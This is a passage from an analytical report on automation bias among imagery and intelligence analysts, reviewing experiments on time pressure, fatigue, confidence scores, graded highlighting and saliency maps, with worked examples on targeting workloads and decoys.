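None of these four studies followed people as they got to know a particular system. The screeners had 32 practice images with the aid, and participants in the aircraft experiments got a one-sentence description of the adviser. The best evidence on longer use comes from radiology, where the results with CAD were no better when each radiologist's first year of using it was excluded.

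Long use of a reliable tool may even increase automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of a detector that is right for months get much more practice accepting its boxes than rejecting them.

Analysts could still learn where a tool fails if they found out which of its boxes were wrong, but in intelligence work they often don't. Suppose 95 percent of a detector's boxes are correct in ordinary scenes but only 60 percent are correct in snow, one box in 20 is in snow, and the analyst eventually learns the truth about one box in ten. After 1,000 boxes, the analyst will have learned the truth about 100, of which about 93 will have been correct. About two of the seven or so errors will have been in snow,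 too few for anyone to notice a pattern. The analyst will have good reason to think the detector is right 93 percent of the time, and will probably apply that figure to the next snow-covered airfield.

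## How time pressure and workload change reliance

An analyst who expects a detector to be right 93 percent of the time still has to decide which of its boxes to check. Opening the original image may take a minute, and finding an earlier picture of the same site takes longer. A check is worth making when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, L is the cost of accepting its error, and C is the cost of the check. (This assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, p × L has to be twice as large to justify it.)

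Suppose a wrong report would waste 300 minutes of other people's work. If the detector has a 7 percent chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 21 minutes, so a ten-minute check is worth making. But if other boxes are waiting, the analyst has to take those ten minutes from one of them. If spending the time there would prevent an expected loss of 40 minutes, the analyst should skip the first check, even though the detector is still just as likely to be wrong.

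A busy analyst who accepts more cues without checking them is therefore not necessarily showing automation bias. The analyst would be showing it if they then reported an unchecked launcher as confidently as a checked one.

The formula also leaves out a conflict of interest, because checking takes the analyst's own time and effort while an error usually harms other people. In a unit that counts finished reports, analysts have a personal reason to check less than the agency would want. So does an all-source analyst under pressure to publish faster with a chatbot.

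### Five times as many targets

The journalist Katrina Manson has reported that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. A hypothetical staff of 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have 28,800 minutes a day to check targets, or about 29 minutes per target at the old volume and under six at the new one.

Suppose also that the machine is wrong about 10 percent of targets, that a 25-minute check catches 90 percent of its errors, and that a five-minute check catches half.

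| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available per target | 28.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Longest check that fits | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wrong targets from the machine | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong targets caught | 90 | 250 |
| Wrong targets accepted | 10 | 250 |

The volume rises fivefold and accepted errors rise 25-fold, although neither the machine nor the reviewers have become worse. The reviewers are also using their time sensibly, because if they gave the 25-minute check to as many targets as possible and accepted the rest unchecked, they would accept nearly 400 wrong targets.

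The unit could also approve only targets that had received the full check. It would then process about 1,150 targets a day, so most of the machine's extra capacity would go unused.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University wrote in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could reportedly do work comparable to that of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about 100 times as many. But many of the 2,000 may have spent their time moving data between systems, and software can take over that work without weakening any check. The staffing figures alone don't show how much of the reduction in staff came from checking less.

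### Experiments with less time

Some experiments have found that people rely more on a machine when they are short of time, and that this can improve their performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) with a highly reliable aid. Operators with enough time tended to ignore the aid's recommendations and did worse than it would have done alone. Operators under time pressure tended to comply and did as well as the aid or better.

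In this case time pressure reduced under-use of the aid. Someone who is 90 percent accurate with enough time but 70 percent accurate in a hurry should overrule an 85 percent accurate aid when they have time and follow it when they don't. But people in a hurry may also follow a poor aid. In one simulated drone search, time pressure made participants depend more on their aid, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not.

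Other experiments found no such increase. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants searched X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure reduced the performance of both those working alone and those whose aid gave its advice before the search. If hurried participants had relied much more on the reliable aid, it should have offset some of that loss.

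When the advice came after the search, time pressure hurt only the participants without an aid, possibly because people who ran out of time knew how little of the bag they had seen and gave the advice more weight. In both experiments, participants with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they still relied on it too little, even under time pressure.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) tracked how much of each bag people examined. The 45 novices used a mouse to uncover each X-ray image piece by piece. One group had up to five seconds per image and the other had up to ten. In half the trials, they had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time. The five-second group detected weapons less well and uncovered less of the harmless bags before deciding. But the aid did not change the effect of time pressure on any measure.

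The aid made people more willing to report a weapon, which makes sense because most of its errors were false alarms. Time pressure made them less willing, possibly in part because the researchers told them that failing to answer in time counted as "no weapon".

Rieger and colleagues give two main reasons why their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments imposed much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In the luggage task, people were also more accurate without the aid than with it, so they had little reason to rely on it when rushed.

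The experiment is a weak test of omission errors because the aid missed only one weapon in each block of 60 bags, so each participant saw just two misses. Even if participants became much more likely to pass those two bags, the overall results would hardly change.

People can also consult a machine more often without believing it more. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, participants matched missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed toward the end. They used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but the researchers found no significant change in how participants solved the problem.

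### When checking means redoing the work

An analyst can check a box around a vehicle at a glance, but checking a plan or an assessment may mean working through the whole problem again. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) asked 247 online participants to check delivery routes proposed by four simulated bots. The proposals achieved 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible result. Participants could revise the routes and had no time limit.

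Participants did significantly better with the perfect proposals than with any of the others, even though they reported less trust in the least accurate bot. Frame and colleagues suspect that participants anchored on the proposed routes and didn't adjust them enough. The experiment can't establish this, because nobody planned routes without a bot. Some drop in performance with the imperfect proposals was almost inevitable, because participants had to improve them to get a perfect score but could simply accept a perfect one.

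The bots' accuracy explained less than 4 percent of the variation in participants' scores on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two. Participants may have learned to rely less on the bots' proposals.

The experiment had no deadline, so it shows only that people can leave errors in a machine's plan when they have time to fix them. Real collection planning is harder. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) describes planners weighing many trade-offs between routes while conditions change and the collection itself has time limits.

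What people check also depends on how much of the work the machine has already done. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, gave 18 participants aids for choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One kind of aid organized the relevant information, while others recommended decisions. When the aids were fairly reliable, errors by those that recommended decisions reduced accuracy more than errors by those that only organized information. When the aids were less reliable, errors by both kinds reduced accuracy.

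The experiment did not compare short and long deadlines, but its results fit the formula. A person given only organized information must still compare the options and may notice a mistake while doing so. A ready-made recommendation makes that comparison optional, and people have less reason to make it when past recommendations have been reliable.

### When correcting takes extra effort

An analyst who has finished checking may still face more work if the machine is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop*, the annotation experiment with 2,784 online workers that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure was labelled "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the correct and incorrect answers themselves.

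Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent compared with 66. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Beck and colleagues describe a weak tendency to accept errors in order to avoid work.

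The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to call the machine wrong, but no worse at telling when it was. The radar analysts and mammogram readers showed a similar shift in criterion, though here people were looking for the machine's errors. An agency might welcome fewer needless corrections to a database of buildings, but it should worry much more about the same shift when people check a list of targets, where one accepted error can matter more than many needless rejections.

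Beck's team proposes having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. In an imagery unit, an analyst could then reject a box with one click and leave the explanation to a colleague. Making acceptance take as much work as rejection would also remove the imbalance, but it would slow analysts down on every correct box.

The researchers in this experiment offered half the participants a 75 pence bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10 percent, but it made no meaningful difference. Because the bonus was so small, the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

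Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that could not be recognized without applying the reporting rules. More time per item would probably help most with mistakes that a careful look would reveal. It would help less when a reviewer doesn't know that two similar vehicles have different launch equipment.

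### Tired operators

Fatigue may not simply make people accept whatever a machine reports. An experiment with 22 US Army drone operators points to a more complicated effect, at least on trust. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested the operators in the Army's drone simulator, mostly after a duty day of more than 12 hours. For an hour, the operators searched a busy area for an important target while a simulated identification system alerted them to possible armored personnel carriers. They had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared.

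The system was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest. Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. But when Wilson and colleagues grouped operators by self-reported fatigue, the most tired trusted the more accurate system more, and the less accurate system less, than less tired operators did. The gap in trust between the two systems was 0.41 points among the least tired and 5.02 among the most tired.

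The result rests on very few people, since dividing 22 operators by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. The team had planned for 34, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. The operators also rated their fatigue after the mission, so a frustrating system may have made some of them feel more tired. The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggestions but report no results on use. The experiment therefore suggests that fatigue may have affected how operators felt about the system, but it does not show whether fatigue affected their acceptance of its errors.

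Wilson's team cites two other studies that did examine use. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, found that sleep-deprived operators were more sensitive to an aid's failures when deciding whether to use it. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied 131 people controlling several simulated drones. Those with less reliable automation depended on it less as they grew tired.

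One explanation is that monitoring an aid is an extra task. A tired operator can save effort either by accepting alerts without checking them or by ignoring them and concentrating on the main search. Ignoring them is more attractive when many are wrong. At the end of a long shift, an analyst with a mediocre detector may stop looking at its boxes altogether, including the correct ones.

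## Whether showing uncertainty helps

If each box showed how likely it was to be right, a tired analyst could save effort by skipping only the least likely ones instead of ignoring them all. Designers can show this likelihood in several ways, and analysts must respond differently to each to benefit from it.

The simplest way to show uncertainty is to give one accuracy figure for the whole system, such as "80 percent of boxes are correct". An analyst can use it to decide how much evidence to demand for boxed objects in general, as the Israeli radar analysts seem to have done, but it doesn't help separate good boxes from bad ones. A confidence score on each box can, provided the analyst spends more time on low-scoring boxes than on high-scoring ones.

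Graded marking replaces boxes with shading that grows stronger as the software's confidence rises. It requires no arithmetic, but the analyst must keep searching the faint and unmarked areas after checking the bright ones. Verbal terms such as "likely" suit written reports but help only if the reader understands the intended probability. If an agency defines "likely" as anything from 55 to 80 percent, the chance of error is between 20 and 45 percent, a range that may be too wide for deciding whether a check is worth the time.

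### What a confidence score has to mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score turn out to be real. Of 100 objects marked "80% likely" to be launchers, about 80 should be launchers. An agency has to test calibration separately at each score level, because scores that are too high in one range and too low in another can look accurate on average.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help an analyst decide which detections to check. Suppose a detector marks 1,000 objects as launchers, 700 of them correctly, and scores every one at 70 percent. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the analyst learns no more from them than from a single accuracy figure for the whole system. Now suppose a second detector scores 500 of the objects at 95 percent, of which 475 are launchers, and the other 500 at 45 percent, of which 225 are launchers. It is just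 as well calibrated, but an analyst with time to check only half the objects could find 275 of the 300 errors by checking the low-scoring half, compared with about 150 by checking a random half.

### Unfamiliar terrain and decoys

Calibration holds only for images like those on which the agency tested the software. Suppose half the candidate objects in the test images were launchers, and the appearance that the software scores at 80 percent was four times as common among launchers as among other objects. In a new region, only one candidate in ten is a launcher. If that appearance is still four times as common among launchers, about 31 of every 100 objects marked "80% likely" will be launchers.

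The agency could correct for this if it knew how common launchers were in the new region. Snow is harder to correct for because it changes how the objects look, and the software still scores a snow-covered truck even if its training images contained none.

Decoys also change what the scores mean. Suppose 100 objects are marked "80% likely" to be launchers, and 80 of them are. If an opponent sets out one decoy for every launcher, and the decoys earn the same scores, 180 objects are now marked "80% likely" and only 44 percent of them are launchers. Camouflage instead gives real launchers low scores, so an analyst short of time will skip them.

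An inaccurate score can therefore be worse than none. In the previous section's example, a wrong report wasted 300 minutes and a check took ten. If the analyst knows only that the detector is right 93 percent of the time, the expected loss from not checking is 21 minutes, so the check is worth making. A score of 98 percent lowers that expected loss to six minutes, so the analyst skips the check. But if objects with that score are launchers only 80 percent of the time, the expected loss is actually 60 minutes.

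Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or its output conflicts with other sources. An imagery unit may struggle to confirm enough cases to do this. If it checks the first 20 objects marked "80% likely" and finds that 12 are real, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, so the scores might be badly wrong or nearly right.

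### Telling people the false alarm rate

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), the published version of Knocton's thesis, tested whether it helps to tell people how often a detector gives false alarms. The 70 participants came from Dalhousie University in Canada and were not sonar operators. They searched sonar images of the seafloor for mines, which the researchers had digitally inserted into half of the images. In some blocks, an automatic target recognition (ATR) system, whose errors the researchers controlled, drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine.

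The automatic target recognition (ATR) system had two settings and was right on 83 percent of images at both. At the low setting, it falsely marked 6 of 50 mine-free images and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the high setting, it falsely marked 12 and missed 5. Every participant used both settings, and the researchers told half of them which one was in use and what false alarm rate to expect.

The informed participants trusted the ATR more. Their criterion, c, also changed less between the low and high settings, falling from 1.12 to 1.09, while the uninformed group's fell from 1.12 to 1.01. Knocton and colleagues suggest that the uninformed group's fall may reflect automation bias, since mines were no more common when the ATR marked more of them. But the shift was small, and both groups were very cautious about reporting mines. Half the images contained mines, so being a little more willing to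 report them would probably have helped.

Knowing the false alarm rate did not significantly improve sensitivity. Participants were right on 81 and 82 percent of images with the ATR, compared with 84 percent in their second block without it and 83 percent for the ATR alone. The paper does not report results separately for images with wrong rectangles, so it cannot show whether informed participants caught more of the ATR's errors.

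The false alarm rate given to participants may also have been hard to use. The script told them to expect false alarms on 12 or 24 percent "of the trials", but those were shares of the mine-free images. As shares of all images, the rates were 6 and 12 percent. Someone looking at a rectangle mainly needs to know the precision, which is the share of rectangles that mark a real mine. Precision was 87 percent at the lower false alarm rate (39 of 45 rectangles) and 79 percent at the higher one (45 of 57). Doubling the false alarm rate sounds much worse than an eight-point drop in precision. Knocton and colleagues recommend telling people the precision in future experiments.

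### Confidence that changes from case to case

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence in the case at hand. Price (2012) reports in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* that the overall reliability figure was 70 percent and that the updated display also showed confidence levels from the previous four trials.

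Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, pilots who had only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially under high workload. This is good evidence that showing uncertainty can reduce commission errors among professionals.

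Both groups had an aid, so the comparison does not show whether pilots given wrong advice did better with updated confidence than they would have with no aid. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, a 2001 experiment on the same problem, compared nine unaided pilots with 18 who had one of two aids. When the information was wrong, the aided pilots performed worse than the unaided ones. Wrong information hurt performance particularly badly when the aid gave commands and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Updated confidence may therefore reduce this harm without eliminating it.

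Pilots' greater willingness to reverse a decision might not carry over to imagery analysts. When a response to icing fails, the pilot can tell from the aircraft's behavior during the same approach and try something else. Imagery analysts seldom get feedback that quickly.

Reading a confidence display takes attention too. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had to watch for an equipment failure once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. According to Price, McGuirl and Sarter took the lack of any difference between the groups to mean that the confidence display added no burden. Price objects that the test couldn't have revealed a burden, because everyone failed it.

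Price's own experiment found no benefit from confidence displays. Participants chose prescription drug plans with help from an aid that recommended one, and they could accept its choice, reject it or inspect the details. Across two studies, Price tried formats ranging from numbers and bars to facial expressions. In the drug-plan task, the type of display affected neither the trust people reported nor the trust they showed in behavior, and people with no confidence display did no differently. Participants received feedback after every choice, so they may have judged the aid by its record and ignored its stated confidence.

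That explanation could also apply to Spain's finding that stated confidence affected compliance with an aid. Price points out that in the experiment Spain and Bliss published in 2009, targets were present in 75 percent of the trials with a stated confidence of 75 percent, and likewise at 50 and 25 percent. Participants could have been responding to the stated confidence or to how often they found a target. Price argues that researchers should also test cases where confidence is high and the advice is wrong, which is the situation a good decoy would create.

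### Shading instead of boxes

Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, tested graded marking on overhead imagery. Online workers with no expertise searched gray satellite images for a McDonald's restaurant. A neural network estimated the probability that each part of an image contained one. In some images a red tint grew stronger with that probability, and in others red boxes marked every peak in probability above 50 percent. No image contained more than one restaurant, but the typical image had six boxes, so at least five of them were wrong.

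The tint marks where a target may be. It looks like the heat maps used to explain classifiers, but it does not show which pixels influenced the output.

In one experiment, 90 people searched for restaurants in images, two-thirds of which contained one, and a buzzer sounded when they clicked on the wrong place. With the tint, they found 71 percent of the restaurants, compared with 63 percent with boxes and 44 percent with no marks. Some restaurants scored below 50 percent and so had no box. People found significantly more of these with the tint than with boxes or no marks, and the results with boxes and with no marks did not differ significantly.

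The tint therefore reduced omission errors on targets that a box-drawing detector would have missed. A restaurant that scores 40 percent still gets some color, but a launcher whose camouflage lowers its score to 1 percent would get almost none, and the analyst would be no better off than with boxes.

People also took longer on empty images when they had the tint, averaging 11.3 seconds compared with 9.4 without marks. Over 10,000 empty images, that would add about five hours. The extra time might be worthwhile if it came from more careful searching, but in wide-area work nearly all of it would go on images with nothing to find.

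A further experiment with 90 people removed the buzzer and allowed one answer per image. Participants found 34 percent of the restaurants with the tint, 29 percent with boxes and 18 percent without marks. Sensitivity was higher with either marking than with none, though the tint's advantage over boxes was borderline (p = .057).

The experiment can't settle whether the marks led people to make more commission errors, because either the paper's description of these errors or its d′ values must be wrong. Kneusel and Mozer write that both kinds of marking made people more likely to report a restaurant in an empty image, with no significant difference between the two. But calculating from their d′ values and hit rates with the paper's formula implies that people reported a restaurant in about 22 percent of empty images without marks, 11 percent with boxes and 9 percent with the tint.

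Other results show that people did use the gradations. When they had to keep searching until they found the restaurant, their search times correlated more strongly with the network's confidence with the tint (−0.43) than with boxes (−0.25). In a simpler search for handwritten digits, random shading appeared to make people do worse than no shading. Similarly, an analyst who has learned to follow a detector's scores could do worse than with no scores if they have become meaningless in unfamiliar terrain.

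The updated confidence shown to pilots and the tint on satellite images changed decisions most clearly. Telling people the false alarm rate mainly raised their stated trust and steadied their criterion, without helping them distinguish mines from other objects. This is probably because a system-wide rate is the same for correct and incorrect boxes. The West Point cadets similarly heard the same description of their adviser whether its advice was right or wrong. Price's null result shows that even case-by-case confidence may not help when people have other ways to judge the machine. None of these experiments tested how people act when a machine labels its finding "likely".

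### How sure analysts are themselves

A low score can prompt a second look only if the analyst is willing to become less certain. In early 2020, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries, compared analysts' certainty with a machine's. Terry Busch, technical director of the agency's MARS data program, described the test in remarks reported in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area*.

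Four analysts and a machine had to determine whether a particular ship was in US waters. With all the data available, they agreed that it was. The experimenters then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System, which tracks ships worldwide, leaving only reports, mainly from social media and other open sources. According to Busch, the machine's confidence fell more than the analysts' did.

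This was a comparison of stated confidence, and Nextgov does not describe the analysts as seeing the machine's output, so it isn't evidence about automation bias. Busch also attributed the caution partly to "those responsible for doing the machine learning", so it may partly reflect human judgment.

One ship also cannot show whose confidence was better calibrated. If the ship was in US waters, an analyst's estimate of 90 percent would be closer to the truth than a machine's estimate of 60 percent. Showing that the analysts were overconfident would take many cases, including some where the ship was elsewhere. Nextgov called the results preliminary and gave no confidence figures. Busch himself warned that the agency had seen a machine "retrain itself to error".

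A small change could turn the test into an experiment on reliance. After removing the tracking feed, the experimenters could show half the analysts the machine's confidence score and see whether those analysts lowered their own confidence. The experiment would have to include cases where the machine gave a wrong answer a high confidence score. Otherwise, an analyst who copied the machine's score would look well calibrated.

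## Whether heat maps and other explanations help

A confidence score does not explain why the software chose a label, so developers often add a saliency map, a heat map over the image that is meant to show which pixels influenced the classifier's output. An analyst can reject a "launcher" label if the map shows that it came from a shadow beside a barn, but may accept a wrong label if the map looks sensible.

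### How a saliency map works

An image classifier turns the brightness of an image's pixels into a score for each class, such as "launcher", "truck" or "building", and reports the class with the highest score. To make the simplest kind of saliency map, software takes that score and calculates how much it would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. It then colors each pixel by the size of the change. In symbols, the map is

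E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the image and S is the class score.

Suppose a classifier computes a launcher score from three pixels as S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2x₃. The gradients are 3, 0.5 and −2, so brightening the first, second or third pixel by 0.1 changes the score by 0.3, 0.05 or −0.2. Many heat maps ignore the minus sign, so they would show the first pixel as brightest, then the third, with the second nearly dark. In a real network the score does not change linearly with the pixels, so the gradients hold only for small changes to the image they were computed for.

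The map shows where the score is sensitive, which may not be where most of the evidence came from. If a launcher's long tube has already pushed the score close to its maximum, making the tube slightly brighter barely changes the score, and the tube may look dark on the map. The integrated gradients method addresses this by adding up the gradients over a series of images that runs from a blank one to the real one. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network and produces a coarse patch of color rather than fine detail.

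None of these calculations uses the object's true identity. When a network misclassifies a water tank as a launcher, the software can map the tank's launcher score as easily as it would a real launcher's.

### A convincing map of a decoy

If an opponent puts a decoy at a known missile base, the classifier might label it a launcher, and the heat map might highlight its tube and wheels. The map would look sensible to the analyst because they expected a launcher there and would have checked the same parts. But a real launcher would have produced much the same map, so the map would do little to help the analyst tell the two apart.

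If maps look sensible for 95 percent of real launchers and 95 percent of decoys, a sensible map is no evidence either way, so an analyst who thought there was a 60 percent chance of a real launcher should still think so after seeing the map. Maps are more useful against other errors, such as mistaking a shadow for a launcher. If a patch of shadow were the only alternative to a launcher, and maps looked sensible for only half of such patches, a sensible map should raise the estimate from 60 to about 74 percent.

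*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations in clinical decision support, lists plausibility and faithfulness among the criteria for judging an explanation. A heat map is plausible if it makes sense to the person looking at it and faithful if it reflects how the classifier produced its output. The decoy's map could be both, because the classifier did respond to the tube and wheels.

Radiology has the same problem. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that heat maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and other features that appeared alongside a disease in the training images but have nothing to do with it. When a map highlights a pen mark, the radiologist can at least see that something is wrong. Unreliable maps that match a clinician's intuition are a greater concern, according to the review, because they can increase misplaced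 trust.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

Some heat maps do not accurately show how a network reached its output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer, starting from the output layer. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network's output should change substantially.

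Maps made with plain gradients and with Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomized the network's layers. Maps made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same, as did those made with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although by one numerical measure the map had stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

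A second test used networks trained to memorize shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced maps that highlighted plausible parts of the picture, such as most of a handwritten digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such a program could draw the same outline of a launcher with no information about launchers. An analyst who sees a launcher neatly outlined on a map may therefore mistake the outline for evidence that the classifier recognized its shape.

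*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found likewise that maps from methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the model's weights are randomized. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the randomization test depends on the images. On pictures built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

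Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 may therefore have come partly from the test images, and a method's result on photographs of birds may not hold for radar images of vehicles. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same tests to software that both locates and names objects, which is closer to what imagery analysts use. An agency could run these tests on its own detector and images. If a method passed, that would show that its maps depend on the detector, but not that they help anyone catch the detector's errors.

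### Clinicians with wrong advice

To test whether explanations reduce automation bias, researchers have to show people wrong outputs with and without explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large experiment of this kind by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They recruited 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used chest X-rays, symptoms and test results to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. After two cases without AI, each clinician judged three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

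Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore reduced the biased model's harm by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slight harm to a benefit of about seven points, and even seven points would not offset the 11.3-point loss.

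Unlike the decoy's map, these explanations gave clinicians a reason to distrust the biased model, because they showed that it was responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians may not have noticed this, or may not have known what it meant. An imagery analyst might similarly see a heat map highlight the concrete around a vehicle and assume that the concrete is somehow informative.

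A 2024 experiment compared two types of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray. Three radiologists on the research team prepared both types of explanation to imitate a good AI system.

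| Advice | Accuracy, boxes / examples | Time spent on advice, boxes / examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% / 85.3% | 19.0 / 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | 23.6% / 26.1% | 19.6 / 23.5 seconds |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation, and the small difference between the two types could easily be chance. Physicians spent hardly any longer on wrong advice than on right advice, so neither type seems to have prompted them to look more closely when the advice was wrong. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw boxes, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers warn that this could reduce under-use of the AI but increase reliance on incorrect advice.

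The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type of explanation was better or worse than none. It also had no unaided group, so it can't rule out that hard cases caused some of the wrong diagnoses.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several forms of explanation in a board game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the machine, and sometimes increased them. Yet people given explanations finished faster and were often more accurate overall. Both results could occur if people accepted the machine's suggestions more readily and most of the suggestions were right, as in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

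### An experiment in which maps halved the errors

A 2026 mammography study provides contrary evidence. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM heat maps. The team secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category of suspicion.

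When the altered advice appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 36.1 percent of cases without heat maps and 17.8 percent with them. When it appeared after a first reading, they wrongly changed their answer in 33.9 percent of cases without heat maps and 17.2 percent with them. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, but each experience group had only two people.

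The order of the sessions weakens this result. Before the heat maps appeared, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice and had spent a whole session with an AI whose advice was often wrong. They might have followed the AI less in the third session even without the maps.

The way the researchers created the errors, by changing the recommendation after the AI had made it, may matter more. If the heat map still came from the original calculation, it may have fitted the original recommendation better than the altered one, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. When a classifier mislabels a decoy, there is no such mismatch, because the wrong label and the map come from the same calculation. Jabbour's biased models are closer to that situation, and explanations of their output helped little if at all.

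### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best argument for explanations is that they can make checking a machine's answer easier than doing the task again. In the earlier example, accepting a detector's output unchecked had an expected loss of 21 minutes. If the detector only flags a large scene as containing a launcher, and searching the scene takes 30 minutes, the analyst should skip the check. A heat map that marks the supposed launcher would make the check worthwhile if it cut the time to two minutes.

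A heat map adds much less when the software has already drawn a box, because the analyst knows where to look. It also does little to prevent omission errors, because when the software reports no launcher in a scene, the map does not give the analyst a spot to check.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed at least one visible lung lesion. Some had AI support alone, while others also had a heat map beside the image. The map narrowed the search from the whole chest to a few places, and, as the title indicates, performance improved. A 2021 study of people using image-retrieval software found that saliency maps had a modest benefit overall but increased accuracy by 6.5 percent on difficult cases such as cluttered scenes. A red tint helped people find restaurants in satellite images in a similar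 way.

Jabbour's experiment does not meet the condition, because a bright patch on an X-ray cannot show whether pneumonia or heart failure caused a patient's breathing trouble. The clinician still has to weigh the symptoms and test results. The boxes in the 2024 experiment saved time whether the advice was right or wrong, which suggests that they made the advice easier to accept without improving how well people checked it.

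Even a heat map that shows where to look may add little to the AI's label. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, not a significant further gain.

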